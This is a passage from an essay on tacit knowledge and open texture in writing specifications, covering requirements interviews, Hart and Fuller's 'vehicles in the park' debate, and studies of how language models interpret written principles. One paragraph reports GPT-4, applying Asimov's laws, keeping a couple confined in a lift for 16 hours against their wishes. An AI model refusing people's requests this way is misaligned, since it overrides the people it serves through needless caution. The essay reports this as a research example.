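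Collins's example of a master baker shows why this kind of knowledge matters most for specifications. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but Collins argues that they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. An acceptance test has to contain that judgement. A bakery can write down a permitted range of weights and crust colours, but the range records what bakers and customers accept at the time, and it may become wrong if their tastes change, even if the bread stays the same. Collins also mentions a martial artist, who could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, which a specification that required only victory would allow.

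The kinds usually occur together, so a single request may need all of them. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* also objects that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task. On Collins's account, a robot that rode by the formula would make human cycling "not quite so tacit after all", even though the human riders had not changed. The objection is persuasive as philosophy of knowledge, but Collins's emphasis on the task is the useful one for writing specifications, because a correct description of a task can go into a specification no matter who worked it out.

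### Ryle's regress

Before Polanyi, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skill cannot consist in following stated rules, in a 1945 lecture, "Knowing How and Knowing That", and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the view that acting intelligently means first considering a proposition about how to act and then following it.

Acting intelligently cannot always require considering a proposition first, because considering a proposition is itself something a person can do well or badly. They may pick an irrelevant one or misjudge how it applies. If the requirement held, they would first have to consider a second proposition about how to choose and apply the first, then a third about the second, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently, but people do. Ryle imagines a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and maxim they can think of. The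 pupil can memorise them all, recite them on demand and still play stupidly.

Ryle's regress argument is about what happens when a person acts. It gives a reason not to expect an expert to state the rules of a skill, but it does not prove that no set of rules could describe what the expert does. A chess program, for example, consists of instructions, and the regress never starts because the computer carries them out without considering anything.

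In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the regress. They argue that people can use knowledge without first considering it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the handle will open the door, without rehearsing that proposition beforehand. Stanley and Williamson also claim that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They note that "knows how to" behaves grammatically like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which describe knowledge of facts. In their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some particular way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must also know this under a "practical mode of presentation", which means roughly that she grasps it as someone who can act on it would.

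If Ryle's critics are right, the cyclist knows a fact, which is that *this* is a way for her to ride. But she may be able to pick out "this" only by getting on the bicycle. A judge of bread may likewise know that a good crust is like *this* one. A verifier cannot use either statement. Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle or his critics are right, but someone writing a specification faces much the same problem either way.

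### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, applied Polanyi's remark to automation. To program a computer in the conventional way, a programmer must understand every step of the task, but people carry out many tasks without that understanding. Autor's examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. He called this constraint Polanyi's paradox and expected work that demands flexibility, judgement and common sense to remain very hard to automate.

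Engineers already had ways to automate tasks that people performed using tacit skill. One was to simplify the surroundings until the task no longer needed that skill. Robots fitted windscreens on assembly lines, where every car arrived in the same position, while human technicians replaced broken windscreens elsewhere. Google's experimental car relied on maps that people had prepared in painstaking detail, and it signalled its human operator to take over if it encountered something like a police officer directing traffic.

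The other way was machine learning, which Autor described as an attempted "end-run" around the paradox. If a programmer writes a program to identify chairs in pictures and defines a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss chairs that lack arms or a back. If the programmer makes those features optional, the program will start to accept tables. In machine learning, people supply many correctly labeled pictures instead of a definition. A training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its answers match the labels, and the model can then classify new pictures.

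Autor found the results at the time inconsistent, and doubted that a system trained on examples would grasp what a chair is for. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, but a person can work out that it would be uncomfortable to sit on. Systems trained on examples have since learned to identify birds and write persuasive paragraphs. On these tasks the paradox was a much weaker barrier than the forecast suggested, and Autor was right that training on examples was a way past it.

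Nobody had to discover the rules to make this progress. Autor notes the irony that programmers cannot learn from a trained program why it does what it does. Machine learning copies tacit knowledge from people into a machine without anyone writing it down.

Autor's paradox concerns instructions for doing a task, whereas verification needs a criterion for the result. The table separates the two.

| Task | Can people state how to do it? | Can people state what counts as correct? |
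|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Riding a bicycle across a yard | Not well enough to teach it | Yes |
| Finding a proof of an agreed conjecture | No general method | Yes |
| Recognising a pedestrian in a picture | No | Only by labelling examples |

A machine can learn a task from examples even when nobody can write down how to do it or what counts as doing it correctly, but a formal proof that the machine is right requires a written definition of correctness.

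### Recognising a pedestrian

Suppose that a car has a camera and a trained neural network, and must brake for pedestrians. The requirement concerns people on the street. The network, like the software in the zoo's turnstile, has access only to what arrives at its boundary, which here is an image. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, is a list of 1.8 million numbers. A formal specification would have the form

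for every image x: Network(x) = "pedestrian" ↔ x shows a pedestrian

To prove this, a verifier needs the right-hand side as a condition on those 1.8 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write it. A definition that requires an upright figure with two legs excludes a wheelchair user and a person half hidden by a parked van, but admits a shop-window mannequin and a poster on the side of a bus. A child can sort most of these cases correctly, using knowledge that the definition leaves out.

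Developers can still train the network on labelled images and test it on others. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%, provided that the test images are a random sample of what the car will meet. This is a domain assumption, and it may fail in snow or an unfamiliar city. The labels are a specification for those 10,000 images, and a computer can verify that the network meets it by running the network on each one, but they don't specify what the network should do with any other image.

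*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that correctly identified pictures of horses by detecting a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. The tests did not reveal the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection. More generally, several rules can fit the same right answers. A network that tells cats from dogs may behave as if it were using their ears or as if it were using their pupils, and only an unusual animal, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, would distinguish the two.

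Researchers might be able to find the missing criterion inside a trained network. Budding argues that large language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition requires an internal structure that causes the model to behave according to a rule, even though the rule is not written anywhere in the model. Researchers have found some such structures. In one experiment, they altered a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, and the model then answered other questions as though the tower were in Berlin. Budding acknowledges that finding these structures takes a lot of interpretation, and that some may be impossible to describe in human terms, even in principle.

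Even a perfectly extracted rule would describe only what the network classifies as a pedestrian. If the network had learned to rely on a watermark, an accurate rule would include the watermark. Somebody would still have to validate the rule by comparing it with what people mean by a pedestrian, and the only oracle for that is a person who can recognise pedestrians but cannot define them. Using the network as a reference program would not help either, because an equivalent program would share its mistakes.

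Engineers can avoid the word "pedestrian" by requiring the car to stop before it touches any solid object above a certain size. They may be able to prove that the car meets this requirement if they make assumptions about its brakes and distance sensors. But the car also has to recognise what it sees, because people want it to drive on when a plastic bag blows across the road and to leave more room for a child on the kerb than for a bollard.

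## Getting unstated knowledge out of experts and customers

Many missing criteria are easier to recover than a definition of a pedestrian, because somebody could state them if asked the right question. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out, recording and checking what people need from a system. Analysts call the first of these steps elicitation, and they usually do it by interviewing customers and turning the answers into requirements.

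*Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) lists four reasons why a customer may not convey something the analyst needs. The customer may see an advantage in keeping it secret, may not realise its value, may try to explain it and fail, or may not realise that they know it.

### Predicates and classes

Gervasi and other researchers later built a framework around four properties that a piece of information may have. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, applies it to conversations between customers and analysts. Information is *relevant* if it matters to the system, and *accessible* to a person who can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding. It is *expressible* if the customer can put it into words, and *articulated* once the customer has done so. The aim of an interview is to make relevant information accessible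 to the analyst.

The framework also has four classes. Three of the names come from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, who spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The researchers added a fourth, the unknown known. The examples in the table come from interviews by Ferrari and colleagues.

| Class | Customer | Analyst | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Has the information and has passed it on | Has understood it | An art historian wants software that helps match paintings to painters |
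| Known unknown | Has the information but has not yet expressed it | Knows or suspects that the customer has it | How a public administrator currently monitors EU-funded projects |
| Unknown known | Has the information but has not passed it on | Does not suspect that it exists | The art historian's picture archives are on paper |
| Unknown unknown | Does not have the information | Does not have it either | A new kind of lift will need safety certification |

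The art historian knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, in specialised photo libraries, but he never mentioned this because he did not think it mattered to the software. The analyst, who assumed that the pictures were digital, happened to ask whether they were JPEG or TIFF files. The art historian asked whether this was important, then replied that no digital archive existed. The fact had been relevant, accessible to him and easy to express, but he had not articulated it. Without that question, a programmer could have proved the software correct under the false domain assumption that the libraries supply digital pictures.

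Some knowledge is harder to express. Ferrari and colleagues give a stricter definition of tacit knowledge, in which k* is the hidden information, k is something related that the customer does say, and the letters c and a stand for the customer and the analyst:

tacit(k*) = relevant(k*) and accessible_c(k*) and not expressible_c(k*) and articulated_c(k) and not accessible_a(k*)

The art historian said, for instance, that he used the "connoisseurship method". That phrase is k, and k* is the procedure behind it, which involves studying a painter's style and themes in earlier works. Ferrari and colleagues also count the paper archive as tacit, although the formula, read strictly, seems to exclude it because the customer could describe it in one sentence. Calling both tacit hides a practical difference, since one question was enough to recover the fact about the archive, but an account of the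 connoisseurship method might still leave out how an expert recognises a painter's style.

### Misunderstandings in interviews

Ferrari and colleagues simulated 34 interviews to study how misunderstandings arise. The customers were seven software engineers and 11 experts in fields such as medicine, statistics and agronomy. Each talked freely about one or more ideas for new software. Ferrari conducted every interview as the analyst and noted 232 ambiguous fragments of speech, which were those he misunderstood or could not make sense of.

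An analyst who notices an ambiguity has a reason to ask about it, and the answer often contains more than the original remark did. One customer wanted an app to show both the waiting time for a bus and the bus's position. The analyst could not see why someone who knew the waiting time would also need the position. When he asked, the customer explained a goal he had not mentioned before, which was to see whether traffic was holding up the bus so that he could decide whether to travel another way.

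An unnoticed ambiguity has the opposite effect. A customer who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change", because her daughter liked novelty in the movement. The analyst thought she meant a change of speed. That made sense and fitted everything else he had heard, so he didn't ask. The customer believed she had explained what she wanted and had no reason to repeat it. The analyst could have written a precise specification for the wrong swing, but she later described choosing sequences of movements in different directions, which revealed the mistake.

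Writing the requirement in a formal language may not expose such a mistake. Ferrari and colleagues cite Kamsties, who found that people make unstated assumptions as they formalise a requirement and so turn its ambiguities into errors. In Ferrari's interviews, it helped to summarise what the customer had said and let the customer correct the summary.

Customers sometimes worked out what they wanted only during the interview. A doctor who wanted software to diagnose skin conditions agreed with the analyst that its purpose was to reduce unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. Later he complained that general practitioners were prescribing the wrong drugs, and the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the doctor said the main aim was to help a general practitioner recognise when a condition might be severe. A program that cut referrals by missing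 severe cases could have met a specification based on his first answer.

The two groups of customers left different things unsaid, as the following table shows.

| What the ambiguity brought out | Software engineers | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | 59% | 15% |
| Unstated facts about the domain | 12% | 61% |
| Unstated goals | 4% | 8% |
| Something that neither person had known | 16% | 12% |
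| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

The software engineers mostly proposed consumer products and often assumed that the analyst had understood a requirement from the context. The domain experts used terms and working practices that were new to him. An analyst may therefore need to ask domain experts more about their surroundings than about the software.

Ferrari and colleagues call these figures "merely informative" and warn against general conclusions. They developed their categories from the same fragments they then sorted, and they judged for themselves what each fragment had revealed. Most of the interviews with domain experts also took place after they had drafted the framework, so the analyst may have been more alert by then. Misunderstandings that nobody noticed are missing from the 232, so the small share of fruitless cases does not indicate how much the interviews failed to uncover. A clarifying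 question also cannot recover knowledge if the customer never says anything connected with it.

### Watching ship surveyors

Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, compare the common techniques and see limited potential for workshops and prototypes to reveal unknown knowns. They rate open-ended interview questions more highly. Analysts can also discover unknown knowns by watching people work, but in their view this depends on luck, because the relevant event has to happen while somebody is watching.

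*Knowns and Unknowns*, by Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, describes what the researchers learned by observation at DNV, a company that inspects ships and certifies them for international waters. DNV was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record faults. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested the new software with the same group every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, three of them surveyors, and then spent over 80 hours accompanying seven surveyors through storage tanks, up crane towers and on long drives to remote ports.

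In interviews, the surveyors gave simplified accounts of their work and left out details. On board, they could explain what they were doing by pointing to what was in front of them. Within minutes of boarding, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for use in explosive atmospheres, although no checklist required it, and he went on to find many other faults. He attributed the decision to experience and "gut feeling". The researchers could identify some of the clues that surveyors use, such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or signs of stress in the crew, but they could not turn these into a rule for where to look next. The surveyor said that people could learn this only through years of experience.

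Other discoveries were much easier to put into words. DNV expected surveyors to record faults in an app as they went along. They had time for this during short, unpredictable breaks, such as when the crew measured the gas in a tank before letting anyone in. The app required so many taps, and its names for parts of the ship were so confusing, that surveyors took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. The app worked as designed, and it would have passed a test that checked only whether a surveyor could record a fault. After seeing one of those breaks, a developer could add a testable condition, such as a maximum number of taps.

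DNV had also added a chat function, hoping to save surveyors' conversations about difficult problems so that others could learn from them. Surveyors used it for simple questions but telephoned colleagues about hard ones, because on a call they could describe the surroundings and settle the matter in minutes. The developers also didn't know that their software helped surveyors build a good relationship with the crew. A surveyor typically begins with coffee on the bridge and plans the day with the captain around a checklist or a drawing of the ship, often on the surveyor's screen. A crew that gets on well with the surveyor is more willing to open hatches and interrupt maintenance. Surveyors saw these conversations with the crew as an informal part of the job and irrelevant to developers.

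Sporsem and colleagues classify the app's failure as an unknown unknown, although the surveyors knew they were avoiding the app. The surveyors were not aware of how their changing surroundings shaped their work, so they could not explain the problem. Which class a case belongs to therefore depends on whether "knowing" something means acting on it or being able to report it.

Observation takes time and money, since developers must travel, buy protective equipment and stop programming. Sporsem and colleagues argue that even a few days are worthwhile, and that luck matters less when developers want to understand the surroundings than when they want to find particular requirements. This is plausible, but their report, which DNV helped to fund, does not compare software built with and without such visits. They also acknowledge that earlier researchers saw no advantage in any other technique over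 structured interviews. The DNV study does show that a workshop and regular user tests had missed facts that mattered to users.

### Tutoring guidance inferred from conversations

An organisation can give a language model records of expert work and ask it to describe what the experts do, instead of sending an observer. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used an existing collection of conversations with children in first to fifth grade, each ending in a mistake by the child. In one, the tutor says that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child answers that he has ten left. A novice tutor responded by praising the attempt and awarding a point, while an expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

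The researchers who assembled the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework, in which a tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and decides on the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with both the novice's and the expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. A typical result was a list of eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Ask Probing Questions".

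Cho and colleagues compared the inferred guidance with the interview framework in two experiments. First, GPT-4o used each to reply to 122 mistakes from conversations it had not seen. The replies based on the inferred guidance scored 0.246 points higher on a ten-point scale. Then people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one kind of guidance or none, and each replied to five mistakes. Their replies were compared with an expert's replies to the same mistakes. On average, the novices scored 0.843 points below the expert without guidance and 0.429 points below with the interview framework. With the inferred guidance they scored 0.088 points above the expert, an improvement of 0.517 points over the framework, but the uncertainty was too large to establish that they were as good as the experts.

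GPT-4o also scored the replies, rating each from 0 to 10 for usefulness, for caring and, in the experiment with model replies, for sounding human. Cho and colleagues averaged the ratings. The definition of usefulness they inherited did not penalise a tutor for just giving the answer, so they added a sentence saying that a useful reply leads the child to correct the mistake.

To check the scores, eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies between them. Cho and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two judges put the replies in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between the model's scores and the tutors' was 0.707 overall, 0.787 for caring and 0.541 for usefulness. The model is a reasonable substitute for human judges of caring and a weaker one for usefulness. The results were similar when a Grok model did the scoring,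 so they did not depend on GPT-4o scoring its own replies. But the human check covered too few replies to confirm a difference as small as a quarter of a point.

Caring accounts for about three-fifths of the improvement in the model's replies and four-fifths of the improvement in the novices'. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. The wording of the guidance probably explains the gain in caring. Under the inferred version, the tutor should begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, which anyone can do. In the interview framework, "Encourage the student" is one of ten strategies and "Motivate the student" is one of ten intentions, so a novice could follow it correctly without saying anything kind.

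This is weak evidence that the model had found knowledge the experts could not express, because the experts had mentioned encouragement and the framework only gave it less prominence. Cho and colleagues also tried general tutoring tips from two university and college websites. The model's replies based on these tips scored about as well overall as those based on the inferred guidance. They scored at least as well on caring, but 0.4 to 0.6 points worse on usefulness. So the conversations do seem to have contributed something specific to mathematics, even if it was no more useful than what the four experts had said in interviews.

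The inferred guidance is also far from a specification. "Clarify the Concept" helps a tutor who can already tell what a child has misunderstood, but a machine would have to work that out before it could check a reply against the guidance.

### Needs missing from the training data

Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, are less hopeful about language models and tacit knowledge. Models answer factual questions more accurately when their training data contain more documents on the subject. Needs that nobody has voiced or written down are unlikely to appear in web text, audio or video, so Breaux and Singhal expect models to be inaccurate about them and to invent answers. People may trust those answers too much because they are fluently worded.

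The tutoring study is compatible with this argument, because its best guidance came from conversations that the researchers supplied. When GPT-4o wrote guidance without those conversations, the results were about as good as with the interview framework, presumably because the web is full of advice on teaching. But a model could not have learned from general reading that one art historian's pictures were on paper. Breaux and Singhal's argument is strongest for local facts like this, though it is a prediction from other research that they did not test.

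Current models often fail to ask for information they lack. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated customer about 101 websites. Each interview began with an incomplete request, and the customer had a list of further requirements to reveal if asked about them. The best model uncovered 32% of these, and the models found almost none of the preferences about visual style. The researchers had written all the requirements down in advance. Real customers may be harder to interview because they can't always put theirs into words.

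A model can also propose requirements for people to accept or reject, so they only have to recognise a good idea. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of 12 interviews at the security company eSentire and a list of the company's software tools. Nobody had requested automatic screening of recorded calls, but the model proposed it based on a discussion of how team leaders assess their staff. Two of the company's experts judged that, on average, 75% of such proposals would save time. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the proposals as prompts for further discussion, and their preliminary study did not measure how many unstated needs the model missed.

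## Concepts whose boundaries are never fully fixed

An analyst can ask a customer every question that occurs to anyone, record every answer correctly, and still not have a complete definition of an ordinary word such as "vehicle". Even if the customer hides and forgets nothing, somebody may later come across a kind of thing that nobody had thought about, and the customer will then have to decide whether the word applies to it.

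The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in *Verifiability* (1945). Shapiro and Roberts restate the idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) for predicates, words or formulas that are true of some things and false of others. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor any other fact settles whether P(*a*) is true.

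### Cats, gold and mothers

In Waismann's first example, someone checks whether there is a cat in the next room. They see it, stroke it and hear it purr. Suppose the animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Past use of the word "cat" does not settle which, because people have always assumed that cats do neither of these things.

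*Verifiability* was about whether anyone can conclusively confirm a statement, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about knowledge from questions about meaning. The difference matters for specifications because a better test might help an observer who merely cannot tell whether the animal is a cat, but if the word "cat" has open texture, there may be no correct answer to test for.

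A more careful definition does not remove the problem. People define gold by properties that distinguish it from the other metals and alloys they know about, such as its spectral lines. Waismann imagines a substance that passes every test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. Chemists could add a condition about radiation, but the next surprise might involve some other property. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains that Waismann traced incomplete definitions to incomplete descriptions, since one can always add another detail to the description of a real thing. Waismann thought mathematical concepts such as "natural number" were different because their definitions fix them completely. For the same reason, every list of numbers is either sorted or unsorted.

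Many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, would say that gold is a bad example. They think the word refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar metal, so science can discover whether a new sample is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if the objection is right about gold, it offers little help with "vehicle" or "harm", because nothing plays the role for them that atomic number plays for gold.

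Ambiguity and vagueness are easier to deal with. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, but a writer can say which one they intend. For example, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. A vague word has borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how tall a tall man must be, but Shapiro and Roberts show that people can agree on a figure, such as 1.835 metres.

The word "mother" shows how open texture differs from vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who points out that the word is not vague in ordinary cases. Speakers could safely assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine allowed one woman to carry a child from another woman's egg, the old meaning did not determine which was the "real" mother, and people began to use terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A lawyer who wrote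 "mother" in a will a century earlier was not being careless. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, which remains after people have dealt with all the vagueness they know about.

### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) applied similar ideas to law. He imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that without a core, people could not use general words to tell one another what to do.

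In the penumbra, logic cannot settle the case. The rule has the form

for every x: Vehicle(x) → Forbidden(x)

A judge can deduce that the rule forbids roller skates only with the further premise that roller skates are vehicles, which is the point in dispute. Hart concluded that someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and that a sound decision relies on some idea of what the law ought to be.

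Hart used Waismann's term "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. Laws have to deal with classes of people and acts, so they work only if people can recognise particular acts as belonging to those classes. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) notes that Hart considered open texture an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its drafters could not have foreseen.

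In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Lon Fuller of Harvard (1958) objects that even the core depends on purpose. He argues that we exclude a noisy car without hesitation because the rule must be meant to protect either quiet or safety, and the car threatens both. He then asks whether the rule forbids a group of patriots from mounting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

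Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two people: a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but not yet fallen asleep. The law's evident aim is to stop people from using the station as a bedroom. Read literally, it is an unsound and incomplete specification of acceptable behaviour, because it punishes the passenger and lets the other man go.

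Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces how Hart's position developed. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart wrote that legal rules always have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. In 1983 he conceded that a legal system might identify a rule's core by purpose or intention instead of wording, and that such a system could allow the truck into the park. Schauer reads him as still denying Fuller's larger claim that every legal system must work this way.

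Schauer replies that Fuller's example relies on the plain meaning it is supposed to undermine. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule, because poppies are not vehicles. The truck causes a problem because it is a vehicle. The rule clearly covers it, but the result is bad. A legal system can allow judges to correct such results. Schauer argues that it may also choose to accept some of them rather than let every judge or police officer change a rule to suit their own idea of the best outcome.

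In *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, Tamanaha (2008) finds an apparently strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. But Fuller's cases are a problem for specifications even if Hart and Schauer are right about law, because a verifier applies the wording it receives and has no access to an unwritten purpose.

### Going on in the same way

Waismann's examples involve strange events, and he made an exception for mathematics. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), his former collaborator Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a doubt that extends to arithmetic. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the teacher asks for the numbers after 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing that this continues the series in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4". The teacher can explain the rule in other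 words, but the pupil may misunderstand the explanation too.

Wittgenstein held that at some point people follow a rule without interpreting it, because training and shared practice have taught them to go on in the same way. He did not conclude that "add 2" is meaningless. A computer running a program avoids the pupil's difficulty, as it avoids Ryle's regress. But the people who write and read a formal specification still have to agree on what its symbols stand for, such as what counts as a coin at the zoo's turnstile. On Wittgenstein's account, they cannot secure all of this agreement by writing more, even for familiar cases.

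### An electric scooter at the gate

Suppose that a city has an automatic gate at its park and wants an AI system to write the software. The specification requires the gate to stay shut whenever Vehicle(x) is true of the thing in front of it, so somebody has to define the predicate. Ogleznev, citing Bix, gives an example of a more precise definition, a mechanical device for transporting people or cargo that makes noise and pollutes the air:

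Vehicle(x) ↔ Transport(x) and Noisy(x) and Polluting(x)

If the city specifies how much noise and exhaust make something a vehicle, and installs sensors to measure them, a verifier can check the software against this definition. When somebody arrives on an electric scooter, which is quiet and has no exhaust, Vehicle(x) is false and the gate opens.

Once its parts have exact definitions, the predicate has no open texture. It is true or false of everything, including things its author never imagined. The English word "vehicle" still has open texture, and in an unforeseen case the software will give an answer that nobody chose.

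The table compares this definition with a wider one that covers all motorised transport.

| At the gate | Noisy, polluting transport | All motorised transport | What the city would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol car | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| Electric car | Open | Shut | Shut |
| Powered wheelchair | Open | Shut | Open |
| Truck for the war memorial | Shut | Shut | Open |
| Electric scooter | Open | Shut | Nobody has decided |

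The city can stipulate an answer by adopting one of these definitions or writing a third. Ogleznev accepts that people can complete a definition by choosing necessary and sufficient conditions, and a defender of stipulation can point out that a machine can then check it perfectly. This is correct, but it concerns only verification. The city's requirement was a quiet park where people could walk safely. To deduce that from the specification, one needs a further assumption:

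for every x: Dangerous(x) or Disturbing(x) → Vehicle(x)

If the scooter is fast enough to injure someone, the assumption is false under the first definition. The software meets its specification but the requirement is not met, as happened when a visitor jumped over the zoo's barrier. The wider definition excludes the scooter but also the wheelchair, so the city has to add an exception. Each change handles a case somebody has noticed, and the earlier the city settles on a definition, the fewer such cases it will have seen. Stipulating a definition still makes sense if the city would rather put up with a few bad results than have staff argue with visitors at the gate.

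Alternatively, the specification can leave the scooter undecided. The city lists clear vehicles, for which the gate must stay shut, and clear non-vehicles, for which it must open. For anything on neither list, the gate may do either. The city then doesn't have to commit to an answer it has not thought about, but a program that admitted scooters only on Tuesdays would pass verification. Riders also could not know in advance whether they could enter.

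The software could also call an attendant whenever something is on neither list. A verifier can prove that the software always calls and always obeys the reply, but not that the reply is good. The city has to pay the attendant, the rider has to wait, and two attendants may disagree. The software must also recognise doubtful cases. If trucks are on the list of clear vehicles, the software will keep the gate shut to the war memorial without calling the attendant. The city could let attendants override any decision, but then the verifier could no longer prove that the gate never opens for a car.

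### Measuring disagreement about written principles

Developers also give AI systems principles in ordinary English, which the systems have to interpret. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm. GPT-4 was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 kept the doors closed to protect them, while acknowledging that imprisonment could also count as harm. It still kept them closed after being told that 16 hours had passed.

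He and colleagues measured how often interpreters disagree about such principles. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". For their main tests, they drew 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. An interpreter read a rule, a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and judged whether the reply complied.

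Their measure of disagreement was entropy. If a fraction *p* of the interpreters answers "yes", the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when the interpreters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, it is about 0.72 if one dissents and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

The first set of interpreters was a panel of five open-weight language models. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios tested. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of scenarios. One required a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

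He and colleagues then wrote 12 sets of instructions for interpreting the rules. These were based on legal practice and included a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the purpose, much as Fuller recommended. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had divided the panel most. Average entropy was the highest or close to the highest for all five rules when no reading was prescribed. Most of the readings helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. But for the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 created more disagreement in cases where the models had agreed than they removed elsewhere.

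Rewriting the rules had a larger measured effect. In this experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as all the interpreters by following each of the 12 readings in turn. He and colleagues chose the five rules on which these readings disagreed most and had a smaller model propose new wordings. The best wordings reduced the rules' average entropy on the 5,000 scenarios from 0.265–0.413 to 0.016–0.096. One dissent among 12 readings gives an entropy of 0.414, so the most disputed rule initially had about as much disagreement as one dissent in every scenario.

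A rule can have lower entropy without expressing what its author wanted. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version only forbids replies that "promote or condone" them. This makes clear that a soup recipe doesn't break the rule by failing to oppose torture. But it also permits a neutral answer to a user who praises slavery, which the original wording seems to forbid. Most of the seven reviewers did not consider the change a substantial shift in meaning.

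Another rewriting method failed more clearly when it turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that interpretations will match the rule-maker's intent, and they recommend that people review the results.

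Agreement also depends on the choice of interpreters. The equality rule was one of the two that the five models disagreed on most often, but it was the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen2.5-32B applied it under different readings. The improvement from rewriting might therefore be smaller with a panel of different models. Even different models could share a misunderstanding, because they learn from much of the same text.

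Disagreement is more informative because it identifies cases that the author of a rule should look at. But a sample of past conversations cannot show how interpreters will respond to something new. A panel of judges in 1900 would have agreed in almost every case about who a child's mother was, and no one could have predicted the later disputes over surrogacy from their agreement.

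## Deciding in advance or case by case: rules and standards

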